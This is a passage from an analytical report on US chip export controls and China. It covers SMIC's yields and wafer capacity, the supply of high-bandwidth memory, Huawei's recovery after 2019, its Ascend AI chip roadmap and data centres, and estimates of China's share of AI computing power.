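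The extra steps also cost money. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making 5-nanometre chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Because lithography made up about 30 percent of the total cost, the whole process would cost a little under 20 percent more. A subsidised foundry could bear that increase, but the estimate did not include the cost of the extra chips that would fail.

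### How yield changes the number of good chips

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Every additional step can leave a speck of dust, a broken wire or a misplaced line, and a single defect can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area in square centimetres)

A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 90 of the start-up's dies or about 640 phone chips of 100 square millimetres. The table shows how many of each would work, and what each working AI die would cost if a processed wafer cost $10,000.

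| Defects per cm² | Working phone chips | Working AI dies | Cost per working AI die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 597 (93%) | 59 (66%) | $169 |
| 0.14 | 556 (87%) | 39 (43%) | $256 |
| 0.27 | 489 (76%) | 18 (20%) | $556 |

Doubling the defect rate from 0.07 to 0.14 cuts a phone-chip maker's output by 7 percent and an AI-chip maker's by a third. A foundry can therefore supply phone chips in large numbers while still having trouble making large AI chips.

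The first two rows are close to an early comparison of TSMC and SMIC. In 2023, Patel and colleagues heard from contacts in China that SMIC's previous process, N+2, had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and they put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half that. They dismissed claims that SMIC's yield was only 10 percent.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year before. On a 600-square-millimetre die, a 20 percent yield corresponds to about 0.27 defects per square centimetre. The 2023 figure was therefore probably too optimistic for large chips, although some of the chips counted as failures may have worked but been too slow or used too much power.

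SMIC's N+3 process may have lower yields than N+2. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC uses multi-patterning to pack the wires so tightly. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders infer them from teardowns and leaks.

Designers can lose fewer dies to defects by building in spare parts. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing clusters on the die, but the main version uses only 132, so Nvidia can still sell a die with a few faulty clusters. The start-up could do the same, but it would give up some computing power.

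Huawei plans to work around SMIC's limits differently, by stacking layers of 7-nanometre-class circuitry, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires. But each layer still has to come from a wafer, so stacking doesn't help a company that can't get enough wafers.

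### The machines SMIC can buy

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 but reserved its strictest licensing policy for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Most chipmaking machines can work at several process nodes. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC bought machines for 28-nanometre production and used them at 7 nanometres.

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for equipment that suppliers know is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and it barred Americans from helping such factories without permission. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) widened the list of controlled machines. The Netherlands, meanwhile, began requiring its own export licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of equipment to its list and applied the controls to some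 foreign-made machines.

RANE, a risk-analysis firm, reported in September 2025 that SMIC aimed to triple its output of 7-nanometre chips in 2026 using a large stock of DUV machines it had bought from ASML before the rules tightened in 2024. The controls came too late to stop that expansion, but they limit the next one because SMIC can't replenish its stock.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in an older study that Chinese toolmakers had serious weaknesses in almost every kind of equipment, especially lithography and the tools that measure wafers and inspect them for defects. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC have since become strong in etching and depositing materials, but lithography is still the main gap. According to RANE, in September 2025 SMIC was testing a DUV lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a three-year-old Shanghai company, and the machine would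 need more than a year to reach regular production.

Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted the prototype to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In 2023, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's N+3 would be a true 5-nanometre process, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and that Huawei would have chips made with it in 2025 or 2026. The chips arrived on time, but the process is about a generation less dense than forecast.

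### Waiting for SMIC's capacity

Even if its design suits SMIC's process, the start-up has to compete for wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls this competition a more immediate constraint than design ability. Huawei is SMIC's main partner in developing the process, so it is likely to get wafers before a new customer does.

Lithography machines largely determine how many wafers a factory can process. Patel and colleagues assumed in 2023 that each of SMIC's machines could print 165 wafer layers per hour, and that a 7-nanometre wafer needed 60 passes. Fifteen machines running around the clock could then complete about 30,000 wafers per month. If a denser process took 90 passes, the same machines would complete about 20,000. Multi-patterning therefore reduces the number of wafers a factory can complete, as well as the number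 of good chips on each wafer.

They concluded that SMIC's capacity was "not limited", which looks wrong in 2026. DIGITIMES expected 2.1 million high-end AI chips from Chinese makers that year. If every chip contained two dies like the start-up's and each wafer yielded 39 good dies, SMIC would need about 9,000 wafers per month, less than a third of the 30,000 in the 2023 estimate. Phone chips use some of the rest, but SMIC probably also has fewer advanced wafers or lower yields than the estimate assumed. A memory shortage would have limited the number of finished chips too.

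SMIC's accounts are a poor guide to its advanced capacity. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the results were power, memory and controller chips, which foundries mostly make on older processes. The figures show that SMIC's factories were busy overall and that its customers, 91 percent of them Chinese by revenue, had little bargaining power.

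### Finding the memory

The start-up's last major purchase is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Since December 2024, all three have needed a US licence to ship current types of HBM to China as separate stacks. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to the Korean companies. Chinese companies had anticipated the restrictions, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. A start-up founded later would have no such reserve.

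HBM is hard to make because each stack contains eight or more memory dies, joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 97 percent chance of being good and properly joined, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, and 69 percent of twelve-layer ones. A company new to stacking will start with lower yields.

CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is the most likely domestic supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It began mass production of its fifth generation of memory technology in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026, Global Times). The two products it announced were for devices such as phones. Better memory dies would help CXMT make HBM, but it also has to stack them reliably. In late 2025, the trade press reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned volume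 production in 2026. If it kept to that plan, it was about four years behind SK Hynix.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM in its Ascend 950 chips, but didn't name the factory. DeepSeek's service on 950DTs shows that Huawei has found a usable supply, although Shan and Patel reported that many of the stacks fall short of the target. The start-up would have to buy from CXMT or persuade a competitor to share its supply.

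Joining the memory to the processor is probably the easiest stage for Chinese companies. China already has large packaging firms, and the silicon base that carries the wires between the dies can be made without an advanced process.

### Which shortage matters most?

Analysts disagree about whether processors or memory limit Chinese output more. Liang and Li emphasised SMIC's capacity in July 2026. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' article, had argued in September 2025 that memory would run out first. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

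By IDC's count, Huawei shipped about twice that many AI chips in the first half of 2026 alone. Some of those may have been weaker models or used stockpiled memory, but the memory shortage was evidently less severe for Huawei than SemiAnalysis had forecast. Forecasts based on wafers have also been too low. According to RANE, an American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while IDC's figures imply shipments of around 800,000. The official and IDC may have counted different chips, and dies from TSMC added to Huawei's supply.

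In 2026, the main constraint is probably the supply of advanced wafers, with HBM a close second. Both shortages stem from equipment, since better machines would let SMIC make more wafers and CXMT more HBM. RANE also cites the immaturity of Chinese software for programming AI chips, which affects how many customers the start-up can win more than how many chips it can make.

Design software ranks last among these obstacles only because Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens can still sell most of it to China. If the US government repeated its 2025 cut-off and maintained it for several years, the start-up might have trouble finishing its next design.

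## What happened to Huawei after 2019?

Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. By 2025 it had regained nearly all of that revenue, mostly from customers in China, and was again selling phones and AI chips of its own design. Its chips are still years behind the best American ones. Most of the AI chips it sold up to early 2026 may have contained dies that TSMC had made for another company.

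### What Huawei bought and what it could design

Huawei mainly makes phones, phone network equipment and servers. In 2018 it spent about $70 billion on components, of which about $11 billion went to American companies, according to Reuters. It bought server and laptop CPUs from Intel, FPGAs for base stations from Xilinx, memory from Micron, and radio chips from Qualcomm, Skyworks and Qorvo. Its phones ran Google's version of Android.

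Huawei set up its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, in 2004. By 2019 HiSilicon was one of the best designers in the world, and TSMC made its most advanced chips.

| HiSilicon chip | Use | Announced or launched | TSMC process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin 980 | Phones | August 2018 | 7 nm |
| Kunpeng 920 | Server CPU with 64 Arm cores | January 2019 | 7 nm |
| Ascend 910 | AI | August 2019 | 7 nm |
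| Kirin 9000 | Phones | October 2020 | 5 nm |

Huawei announced its first 7-nanometre phone chip, the Kirin 980, two weeks before Apple announced its own. Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could therefore replace many American processors in Huawei's products, but only while a foreign foundry would make its designs.

### May 2019: the Entity List

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The affiliates were in 26 countries and territories. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites an American indictment that accused Huawei of illegally supplying Iran with goods and banking services and of obstructing the investigation. American companies now needed a licence to sell Huawei anything, and BIS would refuse by default.

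The listing did not stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, because it applied only to items subject to American rules, and a chip designed in Shenzhen and made in Taiwan usually wasn't. EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei* explains that foreign manufacturers did not need a licence for chips Huawei had designed until BIS issued a further rule in 2020.

American suppliers including Micron and Intel also resumed some shipments to Huawei within weeks, on the basis that foreign-made products with less than 25 percent controlled American content were generally exempt. Arm suspended work with Huawei in May and resumed it in October, after deciding that its newer instruction sets were British technology.

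Huawei's new phones lost Google's apps, including its app store. This had little effect in China, where Google's services don't operate, but it hurt sales in Europe. Huawei still shipped 240 million phones in 2019, up from 206 million in 2018.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in September 2019 that the company was starting to make 5G base stations without American parts, but a 2020 teardown for the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found American parts in one Huawei base-station unit. They made up about 27 percent of the unit's component cost and included FPGAs from Xilinx and Lattice.

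**Servers.** Huawei kept selling servers with Intel CPUs, partly from stock, and promoted its own Kunpeng models.

Huawei's total revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019. Ren had expected the listing to leave revenue $30 billion below the company's plans over two years. Even if he was right, the listing only slowed Huawei's growth that year.

### May and August 2020: the loss of TSMC

BIS closed the gap in two steps. Its rule of 15 May 2020 covered chips that Huawei had designed if Huawei used American software or the foundry used American equipment. The Federal Register notice still allowed foundries to deliver chips without a licence if they had started making them before 15 May and shipped them before 14 September. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and told investors in July that it would ship nothing to the company after the deadline. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue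 in 2019.

Under the May rule, Huawei could still buy a finished 5G phone chip from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that also uses TSMC, because Huawei hadn't designed that chip. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed this option on 17 August. From then on, a foreign supplier needed a licence for any chip made with the specified American technology, regardless of who had designed it, if Huawei was buying it or it would go into a Huawei product.

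BIS also refused an industry association's request to exempt simple radio chips made with old 28 to 130 nanometre technology, saying the government needed to review every transaction. It was more lenient about older phone networks, promising case-by-case review for items that could support only 4G or earlier equipment.

The distinction between 4G and 5G chips shaped Huawei's phones for the next three years. In November 2020 Qualcomm announced that it had licences to sell Huawei some 4G chips. Huawei's 2021 flagship phone used a version of a Qualcomm processor without its usual 5G support.

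The August rule also ended a temporary licence that had let companies service Huawei equipment already in use. BIS acknowledged comments from rural American phone companies that up to a quarter of them had Huawei equipment in their networks, but it kept only the part of the licence that allowed cybersecurity work.

### Stockpiles and the sale of Honor

Huawei had prepared for a cut-off. Its inventories were worth 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion) at the end of 2019, nearly 75% more than a year earlier. In May 2020 Nikkei reported that Huawei had up to two years' supply of its most important American chips, mainly Intel's server CPUs and Xilinx's FPGAs. Huawei also stockpiled HiSilicon chips from TSMC's last four months of production for the company.

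A stockpile of chips lasts much longer in network equipment than in phones. Suppose a company has 20 million advanced chips. They would last about five weeks if it sold 200 million phones a year, but five years if it built a million base stations a year with four chips in each. A base-station design can also stay on sale for years, while a two-year-old phone chip has to compete with newer ones.

Huawei therefore sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 to a group of more than 30 dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Reuters had reported a price of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). Honor shipped more than 70 million phones a year. As an independent company, it wasn't on the Entity List and could buy from Qualcomm again. The sale also let Huawei save its remaining chips for expensive phones.

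In November 2021, Huawei sold its Intel-based server business to a group led by a state-owned company in Henan province. It kept its Kunpeng and Ascend servers but couldn't easily get new chips for them until SMIC could make the chips.

### The fall in 2021

The table combines the five-year summaries in Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2024* with the 2025 results in Fierce Network's *Huawei releases 2025 annual report* (2026). Amounts are in billions of yuan.

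| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Research and development | Share of revenue spent on research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 721 | 59 | 102 | 14% |
| 2019 | 859 | 63 | 132 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 65 | 142 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 114 | 143 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 36 | 162 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 87 | 165 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 63 | 180 | 21% |
| 2025 | 881 | 68 | 192 | 22% |

Huawei's revenue fell by 255 billion yuan in 2021. The consumer business, which is mostly phones, accounted for 240 billion of this, as its sales halved from 483 billion to 243 billion. Some of the lost revenue went to Honor, Huawei's former phone brand. At an average of 1,300 yuan each, 70 million Honor phones would have brought in about 90 billion yuan, more than a third of the consumer decline. But Huawei sold Honor because of the controls, so the whole consumer decline is a fair measure of their effect on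 its phones.

Huawei's sales to phone carriers fell by only 7 percent, partly because it had stockpiled chips. Part of the fall had causes other than the controls. Chinese carriers had finished much of their 5G construction, and several governments had banned Huawei's equipment. The controls did contribute to at least one of those bans. In July 2020 Britain ordered its carriers to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, because officials thought the new American rule would force the company to use parts they couldn't vet.

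Huawei's profit is misleading for these years. It rose sharply in 2021, mainly because Huawei counted the gain from selling businesses, and fell by more than two thirds the next year. Research spending is a better guide to the company's priorities. It rose slightly in 2021, although revenue fell by more than a quarter.

If Huawei's revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, it would have totaled about 730 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more between 2021 and 2025. The company had been growing quickly, so the lost revenue was probably higher, even after subtracting the revenue that went to Honor.

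### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds, without announcing which processor it used. TechInsights took one apart and found the Kirin 9000S, which HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made with its 7-nanometre N+2 process. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China that week. Three weeks later she told Congress there was no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

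Huawei probably shipped more than 45 million phones in 2024, at least 25 percent more than in 2023, according to a consultancy cited in Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*. The consultancy said chip yields still limited production. Even if SMIC had made the processors for all those phones, Huawei would have needed only about 7,000 wafers per month, assuming 550 working chips per wafer.

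| Phone chip | First phone | Made by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin 9000 | Mate 40 Pro, October 2020 | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | SMIC, N+2 |
| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70, April 2024 | SMIC, N+2 |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70, November 2024 | SMIC, N+2 |
| Kirin 9030 | Mate 80, November 2025 | SMIC, N+3 |

HiSilicon improved its designs in each generation, but five years after the Kirin 9000 it was still using a less advanced process than the one used for that chip. Huawei could sell its phones anyway because most people don't need a chip faster than those of a few years earlier, and because many Chinese buyers liked the brand. Its 2024 shipments were less than a fifth of their 2019 level.

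### 2024: the withdrawal of remaining licences

Many American companies had kept selling to Huawei under licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents that a congressional committee released. The $61 billion was an upper limit on sales, and Huawei can't have bought that much, since its revenue in 2021 was only about $100 billion. In January 2023 the press reported that BIS had stopped approving most new licences.

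Some American companies could still sell chips to Huawei under existing licences in early 2024. That April, Huawei launched a laptop with Intel's latest processor, which angered Republicans in Congress. The Commerce Department revoked eight licences that year, including Intel's for laptop chips and Qualcomm's for phone chips.

The effect was small compared with 2020. Huawei's better phones already used Kirin chips, and Qualcomm had told investors before the decision that it expected no revenue from selling chips to Huawei after 2024. The network equipment and server businesses show no obvious damage, and Huawei had sold its Intel server business in 2021. The laptop business was hit hardest. In 2025 Huawei released models with its own Kirin X90 processor and its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which can't directly run the Windows programs that many customers use. TechInsights found that SMIC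 had made the X90 using the same process as the Kirin 9000S.

### Revenue and research since 2024

Huawei's revenue grew by 22 percent in 2024, with consumer products and car technology growing fastest. Profit fell by 28 percent, which Huawei attributed to higher investment and a lack of gains from selling businesses, according to AP's *China's telecoms giant Huawei Technologies says its profit fell 28%*. Revenue growth slowed to 2.2 percent in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*, reports small gains in the main businesses and a modest fall in cloud computing.

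Huawei's 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan was 1 percent below its 2020 record, but the company had become more dependent on the Chinese market. It earned 52 percent of its revenue in China in 2018 and 70 percent in 2025, according to Quartr's *Huawei (HUAWEI) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Revenue from the rest of the world therefore fell by about a quarter between those years, from roughly 350 to 264 billion yuan, while Chinese revenue rose by two thirds.

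Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan ($27.5 billion) on research in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2018. More than half of its employees work in research and development. The research budget pays for operating systems, car technology and network equipment as well as chips, and Huawei doesn't publish HiSilicon's share.

The outlook for Huawei's server business has also improved. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Kunpeng 950, with up to 192 cores, for late 2026 and the Kunpeng 960, with at least 256, for early 2028. The 192-core version would have three times as many cores as the Kunpeng 920 that TSMC made in 2019.

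### The AI chips that TSMC made for Sophgo

Huawei's AI chips relied more on foreign manufacturing than its phones did. In October 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI chip Huawei released well after TSMC stopped supplying the company. TSMC found that the die matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer connected to the bitcoin-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

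The 2020 rules depended on the foundry knowing that Huawei was involved. If another company placed the order, the rules worked only if the foundry recognised the design or suspected the customer. BIS later responded to this weakness by presuming that advanced chips are AI chips, whoever orders them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, cited government officials in March 2025 as saying that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei had sold 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Each 910B contains one such die and each 910C contains two, so those chips would have needed about 2.4 million dies.

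TSMC's dies could therefore account for more than 80 percent of the total. The real share is probably lower, because some dies would have been faulty or still in storage, and SMIC certainly made some. But much of the apparent rapid growth in Chinese production came from a Taiwanese factory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C.

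Smuggled chips and Huawei's Ascends, usually treated as separate subjects, overlap in this case because a foreign-made die could count as a "domestic" chip once Huawei packaged it.

### The roadmap for Ascend

In September 2025 Huawei published dates and specifications for its next AI chips, after years of saying little about them. The speeds it gave are for 8-bit calculations.

| Chip | Planned date | Operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
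| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 2,000 | 9,600 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4,000 | 14,400 |

Huawei has roughly kept to the schedule so far. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and DeepSeek was serving users on 950DTs by December.

The 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit calculations, at about 500 trillion operations per second instead of 800. Epoch AI thinks Huawei accepted the lower speed to get more working chips from each wafer. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At 0.27 defects per square centimetre, the highest rate in the previous section's table, a wafer would yield about 13 working dies of the larger size or 49 of the smaller. That is enough for six 910Cs or 24 of the 950s, and the 950s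 would provide more than twice as much total computing power. TSMC's better yields had made the larger dies practical, but Huawei could no longer rely on TSMC.

The later chips will be harder to deliver. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both raise the risk that a finished chip fails. Epoch AI estimates that the 970 will come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 arrived.

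### How many Ascends will Huawei make in 2026?

| Source | Figure for 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| Wall Street Journal, as cited by Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips |
| IDC | 572,000 chips shipped in the first half |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies. Each chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for 800,000 chips, little more than half the number in the later estimates.

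Based on the supply of memory, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million chips. These included 750,000 950PRs, which seem to use a slower type of memory instead of HBM, and 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The rest were 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total is close to the Wall Street Journal's figure, which came from Huawei's own expectations, so the two are partly independent.

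Judging by IDC's count, 1.5 million chips seems possible but ambitious. To reach that total, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, 60 percent more than in the first.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. The share is only 6 percent even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. These figures measure theoretical speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. The gap per chip is smaller in memory bandwidth.

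The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that argues for keeping the controls, is more pessimistic. It claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 88 million H100s, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The gap is very large, but the think tank's comparison exaggerates it.

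Huawei's customers would buy more chips if it could make them. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users, which is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell Ascends worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026). A year earlier, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on computing power.

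### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system puts 72 GPUs in one rack and joins them with copper cables. At the speeds these systems use, a signal in copper fades after a few metres, so a larger system needs optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C AI chips across 16 racks. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that it uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. Any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed.

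SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system could perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. But CloudMatrix used about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack, so it needed 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

CloudMatrix's high power use is an affordable weakness in China. The system uses roughly 320 kilowatts more than Nvidia racks with the same computing power, which would use about 240 kilowatts. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and continuous use, the extra electricity costs about $140,000 a year. The Financial Times reported a price of around $8 million for the system itself. CloudMatrix also needs a larger grid connection and more cooling, but China has plenty of power and can build both quickly.

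The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to connect 8,192 chips. Huawei exhibited it in July 2026 at an AI conference in Shanghai, as Li (2026), in *China AI compute race enters supernode era*, reports. At this size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so it arranges them in levels:

1. Sixty-four chips share a rack and have the fastest connections to each other.
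2. Sixteen racks form a group of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight such groups.

Data arrives quickly when it stays inside a rack, but data sent to a distant group of chips passes through several shared switches and may have to queue. The advertised link speed measures how fast each chip can put data into the network, not how fast that data reaches a chip at the far end. Engineers therefore have to divide the model so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together.

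Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's may suit this design, because operators can spread the experts over many chips so that each stores little. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area but found too little evidence from real use to conclude that they make up for weaker chips. These systems also have more modules and switches that can fail.

Huawei has announced a still larger SuperCluster of 64 SuperPoDs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). It would contain 524,288 Ascend 950DTs, more than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in all of 2026.

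### The Horinger data centre

One of Huawei's largest data centres is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so they measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power each building could support. They looked for blurred fan blades and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. Then they used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were probably inside.

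One estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even the top of that range would be about 12 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

The power estimate is plausible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the operating buildings at 170 megawatts, which is about 1.5 kilowatts per AI chip. SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix give almost the same result. The assumption about which chips fill the racks is a weaker part of the method, because satellites can't see the chips.

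A fourth AI building should raise the total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s by the end of 2026. Another, expected in early 2028, would bring it to 141,000. SpaceX and other American companies are expanding faster, so the gap is unlikely to close by then.

Horinger is representative of China's largest data centres. Epoch AI searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The comparison matters more for training than for serving users, which a company can do from many smaller sites. Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold, so most of Huawei's computing power is elsewhere.

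### Could another company do the same?

Most Chinese chip designers would find it hard to repeat Huawei's recovery, and few could pay for it. Anlogic spent about 340 million yuan on research in 2025, while Huawei spent more than 500 times as much. The controls also affected Huawei's businesses differently, so network equipment kept earning money while phone sales collapsed. A company that sells only AI chips has no other business to rely on.

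Huawei's design skill came from years of access to TSMC. HiSilicon had already designed several generations of advanced chips when the 2020 rule took effect, so its engineers could concentrate on adapting that work to SMIC's process, while a start-up has to learn to design advanced chips and adapt them to the process at the same time. Huawei could also put an expensive, low-yield chip into its own phones, where the buyer pays for the whole product, whereas an independent designer has to persuade another company to buy the chip.

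Huawei also benefited from having time to stockpile chips. It did so in the year between its addition to the Entity List and its loss of TSMC as a supplier, and in the four months then allowed for final deliveries. BIS gave Chinese buyers no comparable delay before its October 2022 controls.

The importance of state support is harder to measure, though Huawei has received more than any ordinary start-up can expect. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated this support at up to $75 billion over the company's history, mostly in loans, credit lines and tax breaks. Huawei replied that research grants had come to less than 0.3 percent of its revenue over ten years. Both figures could be accurate, because they count different things. In 2023 the American Semiconductor Industry Association said Huawei was receiving about $30 billion from the state to build a network of chip factories. State-owned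 companies also bought into Honor and the Intel server business, and public bodies favour Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs.

Other parts of Huawei's experience apply more widely. The Entity List alone did limited damage while TSMC could still make Huawei's chips, so a Chinese designer's access to a foundry matters more than its access to finished American chips. Products that need few advanced chips, such as base stations, survive longer than phones or AI servers. A protected home market can replace lost foreign sales, as it did for Huawei and may do for Chinese makers of CPUs and small FPGAs.

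Huawei's success can also hurt its Chinese competitors. Huawei has priority at SMIC, and Epoch AI assumes it will get about three quarters of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, which would leave little for companies such as Cambricon and Biren.

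## How far have the controls held back Chinese AI, civilian and military?

The controls have probably cut the computing power available to Chinese AI developers by around half. The effect on their models has been smaller. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were three to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the measure, and the controls may account for only a few months of that. The effect on the Chinese military is unknown, although military buyers have repeatedly sought American chips.

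The policy is based on the assumption that fewer chips mean less computing power, which leads to weaker models and then to weaker military systems. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls are "not primarily about semiconductors themselves" but about advanced AI. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and that by 2030 a leading model could need millions. If that is right, a country short of chips should fall further behind each year.

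### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI uses customs records to track AI chips, because nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By number of chips, China's share was about 18 percent, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. The average AI chip in China therefore had a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

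Customs records are least reliable where smuggling is most likely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Import records also omit the chips that SMIC makes in China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from every source and converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit calculations.

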